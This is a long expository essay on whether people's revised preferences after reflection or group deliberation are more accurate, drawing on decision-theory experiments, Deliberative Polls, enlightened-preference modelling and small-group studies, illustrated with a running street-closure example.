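The economist Itzhak Gilboa made this thought a criterion of rationality. A choice is irrational for a person if she feels embarrassed by it and wants to change it once someone has explained the analysis to her. If she understands the explanation and is still comfortable with her choice, it is rational for her, even if it violates a textbook axiom. The explanation must not add new facts about the options, so learning about the school would not show that the resident's 7 had been irrational. In 2010 Gilboa asked whether theorists should respond to people's violations of the axioms by amending the theory or by preaching it. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have since tested whether people regard their violations as mistakes.

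The best known of these studies is Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Its 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants first saw general rules for choosing between lotteries and decided, for each rule, whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. Six rules were standard axioms. One was transitivity, which requires you to take A over C if you prefer A to B and B to C. Another six reversed the axioms, for example by taking C over A, to catch people who would agree to anything. Next, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, picked because they tend to produce violations of the axioms. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any decision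 could determine their payment.

About 85 per cent accepted each standard axiom, and about 10 per cent accepted each reversed one. People who had accepted an axiom still violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not. But many corrected themselves when they saw the conflict between their choices and the axiom. The table gives percentages of conflicts and includes an online follow-up with 500 people on a single axiom, independence. Independence requires a person who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same third lottery.

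| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard axioms, laboratory | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| Reversed axioms, laboratory | 20 | 35 | 33 |
| Independence, online | 31 | 24 | 40 |
| Reversed independence, online | 31 | 22 | 41 |

In the laboratory, people treated sensible and silly rules differently, which is good evidence that many of the revisions were corrections by the participants' own standards. But over a third of the conflicts with standard axioms remained. Under the most popular axiom, people should take a lottery that offers better chances of beating any given sum. Participants who broke it changed their choices to follow it only 29 per cent of the time. Fatigue may explain part of this, and some people may not have understood the conflict. In other settings, inconsistency can be deliberate. *Randomization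 advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) notes that people who dislike unknown odds may find inconsistent choices a useful hedge, although it also reports choices that people considered mistakes on reflection.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used hypothetical choices that were closer to ordinary life. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between ways of investing for retirement, and 237 of them repeated the task two to four weeks later. The students saw the same gambles in several formats, such as a two-stage probability tree or a simple list of final probabilities. When a student chose differently in two formats, she was shown both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. About half of all prompts were placebos, in which the two choices already agreed.

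Students who attended both sessions made 46.0 per cent of their inconsistent pairs consistent and changed only 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones. From the first answers to the end of the second session, the rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent, and that of circular preferences from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. Some students took a different amount of risk at a later stage depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment or had simply arrived at that stage. This kind of inconsistency did not decline, with a rate of 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. By Gilboa's criterion, such a choice is rational if the student understands the conflict and still stands by the choice.

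The placebos show that a prompt alone did not make students change their answers, but they do not rule out practice as a cause of the overall decline. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which the share of people who violated independence fell from 32 to 25 per cent over repeated rounds of choices.

### The order of the arguments

Cailloux (2023), in *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences*, models the order in which a person hears arguments. In one example, a teacher favours a new teaching method after hearing argument a and then argument b, but opposes it after hearing b and then a. In this version of the theory, an argument is decisive only if the person reaches the same answer whenever it is the last or second-to-last argument heard. Neither a nor b meets this condition, so unless some other argument is decisive,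 the teacher has no deliberated preference.

That is the right result, but it doesn't help the council much, because the questionnaire will still record a number for a resident in the same position. The number will depend on the timetable, and nobody can repeat the weekend with a resident who has forgotten what she heard. Suppose an organiser claims that either the engineer alone or the shopkeeper alone would have led her to favour closure. No observation of her could refute him, since she can hear only one of them first. Cailloux states more generally that, when there are at least two arguments, no set of observations can verify a theory that lets us infer someone's deliberated preference from her reactions. The 2019 theorem avoids this problem only by assuming conditions that her answers cannot establish.

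Such theories may still be open to refutation, and different people can hear the arguments in different orders. An organiser with twenty small groups could let the engineer speak first in ten of them, chosen at random. If the revised ratings differed between the two halves, some participants' preferences would depend on the order. Cailloux's example of the teacher is invented, so it shows only that this could happen, and doesn't show how often it does.

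### The arguments nobody mentioned

Suppose the plan includes a permit for drivers who bring a disabled passenger to the door. For the resident, this fifth argument trumps the one about her father, and she can now combine it with the arguments about quiet and the school road. If nothing trumps the combined argument, closing the street is justifiable after all, and the 7 fits her deliberated judgment better than the 4.

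If nobody at the weekend knew about the permit, she would go home with a 4 that had withstood everything she heard. A preference survives only a particular list of arguments, and this list left out the permit. Cailloux and Meinard accept this limitation when S* contains only the arguments available at the time, and they expect a person's deliberated judgment to change as new arguments appear. A council that says its participants' views held up under challenge should therefore publish the challenges.

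### Yielding too easily, or not at all

Some participants agree with whoever spoke last. Under the definition, they have no deliberated judgment, because each argument falls to the next and none is decisive. In practice, they report the last speaker's rating. A stubborn participant is a harder case for the theory. If she answers every objection with "nothing matters more than quiet", and means it, that reply is decisive for her. Her rating of 7 then passes the test, although she has weighed very little. Because the model applies no outside standard to her reasons, it provides no basis for objecting to this.

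Nielsen and Rehbeck's online results suggest that some people yield to a principle without thinking it through, so it is risky to treat every revision toward a principle as a considered one. People who had accepted the reversed independence rule changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of conflicts, the same rate as for the genuine axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similarity partly to careless answers online and to the difficulty of this axiom. They also tested whether participants stop to question an intuitive but wrong answer, and found that low scorers gave way to the genuine axiom more readily. Among participants who had broken that axiom, low scorers changed their choices in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent, while high scorers did the two about equally often.

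How an argument is presented can also affect whether people keep a preference. In a 1968 study that Benjamin and colleagues describe, Kenneth MacCrimmon talked with business executives for about half an hour about the axioms and their choices. Afterwards most of their choices agreed with the axioms, but later researchers worried that he had unintentionally nudged them. Slovic and Tversky instead gave participants written arguments on both sides. Participants found the case against the independence axiom more persuasive, and few changed their choices. Talking with an expert in person can make someone feel embarrassed about a perfectly good choice, which is a weakness of both MacCrimmon's discussions and Gilboa's criterion.

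### Standing by a revision because it is one's own

If the council asked the resident on Sunday which of her ratings she stood by, she would probably pick the 4. But if a persuasive neighbour had talked her up to a 9, she might stand by the 9 just as firmly. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust revised choices because people make them knowing more about what their choices imply, but someone who knows more may also be defending a change she has already made.

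Benjamin and colleagues looked for signs that students were only making their answers consistent, in which case they might have revised them in different directions at the two sessions. Across the sessions, 68.1 per cent of the first answers matched, compared with 72.2 per cent of the final ones. The students were moving toward the same preferences each time, but the gain of four points is small enough that many revisions could still have been made only for consistency. The students also gave mixed reasons for revising. For 45.7 per cent of revisions, they said that they had made a mistake the first time, and for another 38.4 per cent, that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the revised choice, but the second fits a newly constructed preference at least as well as a recovered one.

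A fairer test would expose the revised preference to objections as strong as those raised against the original. By Sunday the resident has heard two days of objections to her 7, and perhaps none to her 4, which she reached only that afternoon. Cailloux's rule about the last two arguments suggests giving each participant one more strong argument against her current view before the final questionnaire. If the resident moved back to 7 after hearing about quiet nights again, her 4 would have been a passing reaction.

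### What a group adds

Cailloux and Meinard stress that nobody knows more than part of S*, which is the best reason to involve other people. The resident could think about her father on her own, but she could not have learned about the permit just by thinking. A neighbour whose mother uses a wheelchair might already know about it. People with different lives also object to different things, and an opponent has a motive to look for weak points that an argument's supporters would rather ignore.

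Group deliberation does not guarantee that the arguments cover the subject. A dozen drivers may make the same complaint in different words. It also does not guarantee that anyone will ask the shopkeeper the analyst's questions, and she may change the subject before she has decided whether the engineer's reply works.

Organisers could check whether a preference survives counter-arguments by asking each participant, in the final questionnaire, for the strongest argument she heard against her rating and why it did not change her mind. A participant who can't name one has not shown that her preference survives counter-arguments, whatever her rating.

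## Changes that need no discussion

The resident might have written a lower number on Sunday even if nobody had invited her to the weekend. If so, a council that credits the whole change to discussion will misjudge how the group affected her, whether that effect was good or bad.

### Being asked again

Suppose a council puts one question to the same people twice, a month apart, and does nothing in between. The ratings average 5 both times, and their spread stays the same. The retest correlation, which shows how closely second answers follow first ones, is 0.7, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The best straight-line prediction of anyone's second rating is then

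second rating = 5 + 0.7 × (first rating − 5)

Someone who first wrote 9 should on average write 7.8 the next time, and someone who first wrote 1 should write 2.2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the people who wrote 9 would nearly always do so, but others would usually write 7 or 8 and felt unusually keen that day. The second group has no reason to feel as keen a month later. By the same formula, the council should expect a person who first wrote 7 to write 6.4, so 0.6 of the resident's three-point change would be expected even without discussion.

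The city as a whole does not become more moderate. The spread of answers is the same in both surveys because some people who first wrote 5 now write 2 or 8, replacing those who moved inward.

Regression can also make second answers look more accurate when nothing has improved. Suppose each rating is a settled preference plus some error, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2. With a retest correlation of 0.7, differences between people's settled preferences account for 2.8 of the total variance of 4, and error accounts for the other 1.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the people who first wrote 9 have settled preferences that average 7.8, with a variance of 0.84. Their average squared error is therefore 1.2² + 0.84 = 2.28 in their first answers and 1.2 in their second. For the people who first wrote 5, it rises from 0.84 to 1.2, and over the whole city it is 1.2 both times. An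 organiser who reported that deliberation had improved the ratings of the most extreme participants could be describing only the effect of regression.

A control group solves the problem because its members regress too. If deliberators who began at 9 end at 7 on average, and controls who began at 9 end at 7.8, the event lowered the ratings by 0.8 points, not 2. The same subtraction removes the effects of any news between the surveys and of any thinking that the first questionnaire set off. It works only if the two groups are alike, which random assignment ensures at the start but which can change if different sorts of people drop out of each. The result is an average, so the council can't use it to work out how much of one woman's change would have happened anyway.

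Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, made this comparison for two large online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 71 opinion questions. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 44 questions. The organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to serve as controls. Deliberators received balanced briefings, joined up to four small-group sessions and put questions to experts. Controls (6,101 in 2022 and 1,094 in 2023) only filled in the two surveys. All these counts include only people who completed both surveys. Attending several sessions takes more effort than answering a second survey, so the deliberators who finished may have been a keener group.

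The controls' answers also changed a good deal without discussion. One of the study's measures correlates people's first answers with their later changes and reverses the sign, so a high value means that high ratings tended to fall and low ones to rise. On the median question, the value was 0.591 for deliberators and 0.582 for controls in 2022, and 0.564 and 0.526 in 2023. Because the controls scored nearly as high, the deliberators' values are not strong evidence that talking to others softens extreme views. Two sets of purely random answers would give about 0.71.

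If the spread of the ratings does not change, the measure equals the square root of (1 − r)/2, where r is the retest correlation. These figures therefore put r for the controls at only about 0.3 in 2022 and 0.45 in 2023. With a correlation of 0.3 and a mean of 5, people who first wrote 9 would on average give 6.2 the second time. The questions covered such things as whether invisible moderators should watch over virtual spaces, and few people are likely to have settled views on that. These numbers fit well with Slovic's claim that people construct preferences when they face unfamiliar options.

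The controls also converged. The variance of their answers fell on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 43 of the 44 in 2023, typically by 6 or 7 per cent. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, since by itself it does not change the spread. Survey researchers call it panel conditioning, the effect that taking one survey has on answers to the next. Perhaps people think a little more the second time and give fewer wild answers. Among the deliberators of 2022, variance fell on 43 questions and rose on 28, and the median fall was smaller than among the controls, so the discussion seems to have kept some of their answers from converging. If participants' answers converge during an event, that is therefore no evidence that the discussion caused it.

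### Who changed places with whom

Goyal and colleagues think what matters most is whether people change places relative to one another, which averages and spreads don't show. They measure this with Kendall's tau, which checks, for every pair of people, whether the one with the higher rating before still has the higher rating after. Tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, all divided by the number of pairs.

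Four people make six pairs. The table shows one set of starting ratings and two ways in which it might change.

| Person | Before | After, first case | After, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4.5 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 6.5 | 6 |

In the first case, everyone moves halfway toward the average of 5. All six pairs keep their order, so tau is 1, even though every rating has changed. In the second case, three pairs keep their order (A and B, A and D, C and D) and three swap (A and C, B and C, B and D), so tau is 0. Goyal and colleagues interpret the first pattern as what conformity or plain regression would produce, and the second as a sign that people reconsidered.

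Deliberators had a lower tau than controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 (97 per cent) and on 41 of the 44 in 2023 (93 per cent). The median tau was 0.248 for deliberators and 0.296 for controls in 2022, and 0.327 and 0.385 in 2023. Chance is a poor explanation for such a consistent difference, but the difference is small. These medians mean that in 2022 about 35 of every 100 pairs swapped places among controls, who only answered twice, and about 38 did among deliberators. In 2023, the figures were about 31 for controls and 34 for deliberators. So nearly all of the reordering also happens without the event, and the briefings, experts and discussion together add about three pairs in a hundred.

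Even those three pairs need not mean that anyone's preferences became more accurate. If every participant had answered the last questionnaire at random, tau would have been close to 0, lower than in either event, so tiredness after several sessions could lower it too.

Conformity can also lower tau when people talk in separate small groups, of which the 2022 event had 2,069. If A and C are in one group and B and D in another, and each person moves three quarters of the way to their group's average only because it is the average, A ends at 3.5, C at 4.5, B at 5.5 and D at 6.5. These are the same four numbers as in the first case, but B and C have swapped, so tau drops to 0.67. Someone who does reconsider the question may still move away from the view they would hold with better information, for instance because the best speaker in the group had the facts wrong.

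Tau also leaves out some of the people for whom deliberation may have done the most. The surveys offered "no opinion" as an answer, and the share of such answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 per cent among the deliberators of 2022 and from 9.4 to 7.6 per cent among the controls. A person who goes from no opinion to a 6 has no earlier rating, so the analysis drops her answer to that question. Her 6 could still be judged for accuracy, but not for whether it is more accurate than before.

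### Working out what informed people would want

The controls in these two events received no briefing, so the gap between them and the deliberators includes the effect of everything the deliberators learned from the written materials. Political scientists can estimate the effect of information without holding an event. Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus, Martin Gilens and others have used ordinary surveys to model what people would favour if they knew more, which is usually called an "enlightened preference". *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a post on the blog Bet On It, describes the surveys that the method needs, and the calculation follows from them.

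1. Test people's knowledge of politics, for example by asking how many senators each state has.
2. Ask the same people which policies they favour.
3. Record their income, gender, party, race and so on.
4. Fit a statistical model of how policy views vary with knowledge among people of the same background.
5. Use the model to predict what each person would say if she had the top score on the test and everything else about her stayed the same. The average of these predictions is the public's enlightened preference.

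In this example with invented figures for the street, half the city drives, and half of the drivers and half of the non-drivers do well on a test about the plan. These are the average ratings.

| | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 6 | 3 |
| Non-drivers | 7 | 8 |

The ordinary survey average is 6. To get the enlightened average, the analyst gives every driver a 3 and every non-driver an 8, which makes 5.5. This changes the ratings of half the people in the city, including some drivers whose ratings move by three points, but the average moves by only half a point because the changes partly cancel out. Estimates from American election surveys of 1988 and 1992 also moved in both directions, with the public looking too progressive on some issues and too conservative on others.

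The fifth step is the weak one. The model has no information about what this low-scoring driver would think if she learned more, so it uses the opinions of drivers who already know more. They may differ from her in ways that no questionnaire recorded. Perhaps they read council papers because the plan already made them angry, so that their opinion led them to the knowledge. In Railton's theory, the advisor is a better-informed version of the same person, but the model substitutes well-informed strangers of the same age, income and party.

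A general test may also measure the wrong knowledge. Someone can name every Supreme Court justice and not know where the traffic from a closed street would go. Gilens has argued that knowing facts about the particular policy matters beyond general political knowledge.

Deliberative Polls offer a check because they actually give people information. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to the same respondents. By either method, political awareness strongly affected individual preferences across a range of prominent policy issues. Much of this effect cancelled out across respondents, as in the street example, so collective opinion usually moved only a little, but it moved a lot on a significant minority of issues. The two sets of estimates were broadly similar, which Sturgis takes as some support for both.

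Sturgis's result, that a calculation with no discussion gives about the same answer as a weekend of discussion, may mean that information causes most of the change in opinion at the weekend, but it doesn't establish this. Two methods that both usually predict small shifts in the average will often agree, whatever causes the shifts. They could also share a fault. Well-informed survey respondents tend to have more education than others, and the regression can adjust for education only as well as the survey measures it. If educated people also do most of the talking at a deliberative event, both methods will shift their results toward the opinions of the educated, and the agreement between them will seem to confirm both.

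Information is only part of what people usually mean by a considered preference. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, call the target a person's "full-consideration" attitude, the one she would hold if she had unlimited information and gave it unlimited reflection. An enlightened preference estimate accounts for the information but not the reflection, because nobody knows how long high scorers on a test have thought about the facts they have.

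### Thinking alone

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest in Queensland. The jurors changed their attitudes more in the information phase than in the discussion phase. Goodin and Niemeyer call the private weighing of what one hears "deliberation within". They conclude that it might matter far more than deliberative democrats usually allow, and that there may be ways to prompt it across a whole electorate, which can never meet in small groups.

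*Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, takes the result further. It cites the jury to support the view that jurors need only balanced arguments and evidence and should not be encouraged to communicate.

But the jury's information phase came before its discussion. If some jurors were ready to give up a view as soon as anything prompted them to think about it, they would have changed their minds in the first phase whatever it consisted of. Separating the effect of the information phase from the effect of going first would require other juries that talk before they hear the evidence. The jurors also knew that a discussion was coming, and expecting it may have changed their views before anyone spoke, as it may for Deliberative Poll participants who start following the news weeks ahead.

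An experiment at Google DeepMind comes closer to separating reflection from talk. For *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online and analysed data from 1,173 of them in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a short neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants then gave their positions on a seven-point scale and spent the next seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned activities.

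- She chatted with a language model that had instructions to stay neutral, to ask about her reasons and assumptions, and to help her explore how an opponent might think.
- She wrote answers to fixed questions on the same matters, with no help.
- She watched an unrelated video.

After that she stated her position a second time, discussed the policy with two others by text, and stated her position a third time. The table shows the average size of the changes in scale points, regardless of direction.

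| Activity before the discussion | Change before the discussion | Change from first answer to last |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the AI | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written reflection | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The last column hardly differs between the three conditions, and none of the differences in it was statistically significant. But people who had reflected with the AI shifted more before the discussion than people who had watched the video, and less during it (0.55 points compared with 0.70).

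The video group, like the controls in the Meta polls, shows how much answers change without discussion. About 17 per cent of the group gave a different answer after watching an irrelevant video for seven minutes. If the group's 0.24 points came from being asked again, perhaps with some stray thoughts about the briefing, then the chat added 0.18 points and the written exercise 0.06. The experiment cannot show the effect of the briefing, because everybody had read it before giving their first answer.

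Li and colleagues suggest that the chat let people go through part of a discussion in their heads, so the real one changed their preferences less. This fits the figures, and it would mean that people can get some of the effects of a group discussion without the group. But all three sets of participants went on to talk, so nobody knows where the reflecters would have ended up had they stopped after the seven minutes, or how much of the 0.79 would have appeared among people who answered three times and never talked. The equal totals also don't show some movement back and forth. In the AI condition, the changes in the two stages add up to 0.97 points, well above the overall 0.73, so some people must have moved one way after the chat and back after the discussion.

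The size of a change is also no measure of the thinking behind it. Groups that had reflected with the AI scored on average about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the other groups on a standard measure of discussion quality, which gives credit for justifying one's claims and respecting counter-arguments. The advantage appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start but not in groups whose members all started on one side. The scores call for caution because the language model that conducted the chats also did the scoring, although the researchers checked samples against human judgments and a second model. If the finding holds, the AI group had better reasons for changing their views, even though people in all three conditions moved equally far. Fishkin discounts an opinion according to how well its holder has tested it, so he would then have grounds to trust the AI group's final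 answers more.

It's also a stretch to call the chat private reflection. The AI supplied no facts or conclusions, but it asked the next question, which is much of what a good discussion partner does. The people who thought alone, with only written questions, moved little before the discussion and ended that stage with slightly more extreme positions than the video watchers. They also rated their understanding of the policy lower. Those two results come from exploratory tests with no correction for the number of comparisons, so they may be due to chance. They are consistent with an older worry that people reasoning alone mostly collect support for what they already believe.

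### When giving reasons makes a preference worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, reported that analysing the reasons for a preference can make it worse, although most arguments for deliberation assume the opposite. In their first study, 49 college students tasted strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 among students who had not analysed their reasons and at 0.11 among those who had. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons chose college courses that matched expert opinion less well.

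Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler attribute this to people focusing on reasons that are easy to put into words. A student may like a jam because of a blend of flavours she could not describe. When asked for reasons, she comes up with the lumps or the tartness, and then rates the jam as if these were what mattered to her.

In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks doubt that the jam study shows so much. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had given, perhaps because they thought the experimenters would check. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they had to rely on memory. Five students in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', though five is too few to prove anything.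 Newell and Shanks also describe several failures to replicate a better-known claim, that people choose best when distracted from a decision, but those failures concern a different effect and don't count against the jam result.

A deeper objection is that expert rankings are a questionable standard for a student's own taste. If she enjoys the jam that experts rank last, she has made no mistake. Wilson accepted this, and his follow-up study, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), measured whether people were still happy with their choice some weeks later. The researchers showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about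 their studies. Each student then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

Ninety-five per cent of the students who had not analysed their reasons took a poster of a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. The second group's notes contained about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, which suggests that the appeal of a humorous poster is easier to put into words than that of a painting. An average of 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned the students and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation on a combined scale, although both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons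 faded and the students went back to their usual way of looking at pictures.

Both experiments are small, and the second is a follow-up led by the same researcher, so it is not an independent check. Wilson and colleagues also limit their claim, noting that people who attend to their feelings without explaining them do not show the same disruption, and that a brief exercise may differ from long and careful analysis. The harm seemed to fall mainly on students who had taken few art courses, but the difference between them and the other students was not statistically significant.

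A street plan is also not much like a poster. Most of what matters about it, such as where the cars would go, is easy to state, and the resident, unlike the students, had outside information and opponents to answer. Still, members of a small group are asked to give reasons all weekend. The resident can easily say that the shop will lose customers. She would find it harder to tell a table of strangers what she enjoys about an evening with no engines running, and she may come to give that enjoyment less weight because she struggles to explain it. The people most at risk of this would be those new to the subject, whom organisers most hope to help.

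### Later satisfaction as a test

The poster study suggests a general way to check a revised preference, which is to give people what they asked for and later find out whether they are glad they got it. As in the test of counter-arguments, the person herself is the judge, but this check has the advantage that she judges after real experience.

Satisfaction is also a flawed test. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people tend to talk themselves into liking whatever they chose, and someone who has adapted to a noisy street may say she is satisfied with it. Adaptation makes satisfaction too lenient a test of a single choice. The poster study avoids much of this problem by comparing two randomly assigned groups with the same motive to like what they took home. A council can't make that comparison, because all the residents of a street live with the same plan. Satisfaction also measures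 how a plan turned out for the person answering. If the resident meant her rating of 4 as a judgment about the whole city, her pleasure in a quieter bedroom would not prove it wrong.

A council could still test the accuracy of the part of her rating that is about her own life. It could close the street for six months and then ask residents who had attended the weekend how satisfied they were. If their first ratings predicted these answers better than their Sunday ratings did, the weekend had probably led them away from what suits them. If the Sunday ratings were the better predictor, the weekend had probably helped, but the council would need to compare these residents with others who had only answered the two surveys to know whether the briefing and discussion caused the improvement.

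## Arguments and social pressure in the discussion

Suppose the council finds that being asked again, the briefing and the resident's own thinking account for two points of her three-point change. The discussion accounts for the remaining point. People at her table may have given her a reason to change her mind, such as the danger to children outside the school. She might also have noticed that eight of the nine others disliked the plan and moved toward them to avoid being the odd one out.

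Someone who turns against a plan during a group discussion may be responding to a reason she heard or to social pressure from the others. The reason explains the change if reading it in an anonymous letter would have moved her just as far. Social pressure explains it if she would have moved just as far toward nine people who disliked the plan and never said why. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin and colleagues call these two processes weighing the merits and social dynamics, and they expect only the first to bring people closer to the views they would hold after full consideration.

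A fact about the school is information about the plan, so it is relevant to her rating whichever group she sits with. The wish to fit in would have raised her rating to 8 if the organisers had happened to seat her with nine keen cyclists, but her considered preference can't depend on who she sits with.

### When other people's views are evidence

Following other people is sometimes reasonable, though. If nine neighbours have studied the plan and think it bad for the city, their opinions are evidence about the plan even if none of them explains why. If ten people each estimate the plan's merit with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 2/√10, or about 0.63 points. The resident would usually be more accurate if she replaced her own estimate with the group's average.

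That calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If everyone has read the same misleading article, so that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten estimates misses by about 1.5 points, not much better than one person alone. Discussion also reduces independence. When a fourth speaker agrees with the first three mainly because they agreed with each other, her opinion adds almost no information, so a listener who treats all four opinions as separate evidence counts the first one several times.

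All this assumes that the resident is rating how good the plan is for the city. If she is rating how much she wants it for herself, the preferences of nine strangers are poor evidence, except perhaps those of a man who, like her, drives a frail parent to the door.

Conformity, or moving toward others' views because others hold them, can make someone's rating more accurate. This happens by luck unless the people she follows know something she doesn't and reached their views separately.

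### What people said and how far they moved

Goyal and colleagues looked for the effect of reasons in the transcripts of *Shaping Our Future*, an online event held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. The 617 participants met in 116 groups to discuss eight proposals, including a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting for president and a cash grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. Language models rated each of 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2), and scored how much the speaker backed it up with examples or anecdotes and how new the idea was.

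Groups moved toward the side their members had argued for. A one-unit difference in the average support expressed in a group's statements was associated with a 1.6-point difference in opinion change on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjustment for the group's initial opinion and the proposal. The link was stronger where speakers gave more examples and anecdotes, but novelty made no detectable difference.

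The event had no control group, and some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing, so that what they said reflected the change rather than caused it. However, the opinions of participants who said nothing, on average 28 per cent of a group for each proposal, also moved toward the better-supported side, by 1.19 points per unit, and again moved more where speakers gave examples. Because the organisers assigned people to groups at random, the silent members of a supportive group had no special reason to drift in its direction. This is fairly good evidence that people are influenced by what they hear.

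This is weaker evidence that reasons change people's minds, since a listener who only counted the speakers on each side would show the same basic pattern. The result on examples and anecdotes is evidence against pure head-counting, but an anecdote need not be a good reason. The resident could learn something true about life on a closed street from a woman's story about her mother's wheelchair, or could come away thinking a rare problem is common.

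The estimated effect of novelty is also too imprecise to show that new arguments move people no more than repeated ones. Its 95 per cent range reaches about 0.45, nearly as high as the 0.47 that Goyal and colleagues found for examples and anecdotes, so their data can't show that backing up a point matters more than making a new one. A clear finding of no effect would count against the view that people move because they hear arguments they had not thought of, since new arguments should then move them more than repeated ones.

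Smaller studies that Goyal and colleagues cite had broadly similar results. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2014) studied thirteen groups at EuroPolis, a Deliberative Poll with citizens from across the European Union, and found that statements backed by reasons produced more opinion change. Nakazawa and colleagues (2024) studied 65 people in eight groups and found that sharing personal experiences had an effect.

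### Whose opinions count

In *Change for the Better?*, Neblo asked which people in a group have influence. The participants were 270 students at six universities in the American Midwest. Those at each site lived together and knew one another well. Neblo sorted them into 54 groups of five, each with at least one liberal and one conservative. Without a moderator, every group had to agree on a position on affirmative action, gay people in the military and a flat tax. Five weeks later, each student privately answered the same questions again.

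Before the discussions, the students named their friends, the people they trusted, the people they saw most and the people whose opinions they respected even when they disagreed. Friendship, trust and contact did not predict whose views a student moved toward, but respect did on two of the three issues. Neblo's main table lists these as affirmative action and the military, but his text at one point lists the military and the flat tax, so the result for the military is the most certain. Respect also had more influence in groups whose discussions were better, as judged by two coders from recordings. This suggests that students listened more closely to people they respected, rather than only copying them.

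This is close to the sensible kind of following described above, but Neblo measured the respected students' opinions after the discussion, along with everyone else's. Two people who respect each other may think alike, hear the same good argument and change their opinions in the same direction without either influencing the other.

The recordings show more clearly how an argument influenced the discussions. Beforehand, 113 of the 270 students thought affirmative action always illegitimate, the most popular answer. These students tended to open by attacking quotas. When others pointed out that two of the milder options involved no quotas, the opponents often had little left to say. Thirty-five of the 54 groups eventually accepted race and gender as "some consideration" in hiring, and the number of students who privately chose that answer rose from 41 to 92. A pull toward the most popular initial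 view can't explain this shift, because that view was that affirmative action is always illegitimate.

In the tax discussions, few students knew much about the subject, and over a third of the groups confused a flat tax with a simpler one. Students with dominant personalities had a large influence on their groups' decisions, which they had not had on the other two issues, and members of racial minorities had less influence than white students. Neblo's explanation is that social power sways people when they lack the knowledge to answer each other. If he is right, a poor briefing leaves people both ignorant and more easily influenced by whoever sounds sure.

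### Group polarization

The resident's table would show the group polarization Sunstein warns about if its average rating fell from 4 out of 10 to 3, further in the direction it already leaned. Regression to the mean would not explain this shift, because it pulls extreme answers toward the average.

Psychologists have two main explanations, one of which is a skewed pool of arguments. For example, there may be six good arguments for closing the street and six against, but the members of a group that mostly opposes the plan together know five of those against and only one in favour. Each member arrives knowing two or three of these six arguments. By the end everyone has heard them all, and so everyone likes the plan less. Nobody has given in to pressure, and each person may have weighed the arguments honestly.

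The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and have others see them, as holding admirable views. Once they learn the group's views, they shift toward the position the group seems to admire, and sometimes past it. *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* (Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2026) describes a 1975 experiment by Burnstein and Vinokur that complicates this explanation. Learning what others had chosen changed people's own choices only if they also wrote down arguments about the decision. Perhaps people who see that they are in the minority think of reasons the majority might have had, in which case the two explanations overlap.

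When a group's pool of arguments is skewed, the simple rule that reasons improve accuracy and social influence harms it can fail. A person can change her preference entirely because of the arguments she heard and still end up further from her considered preference, if her group knew only half of the relevant reasons.

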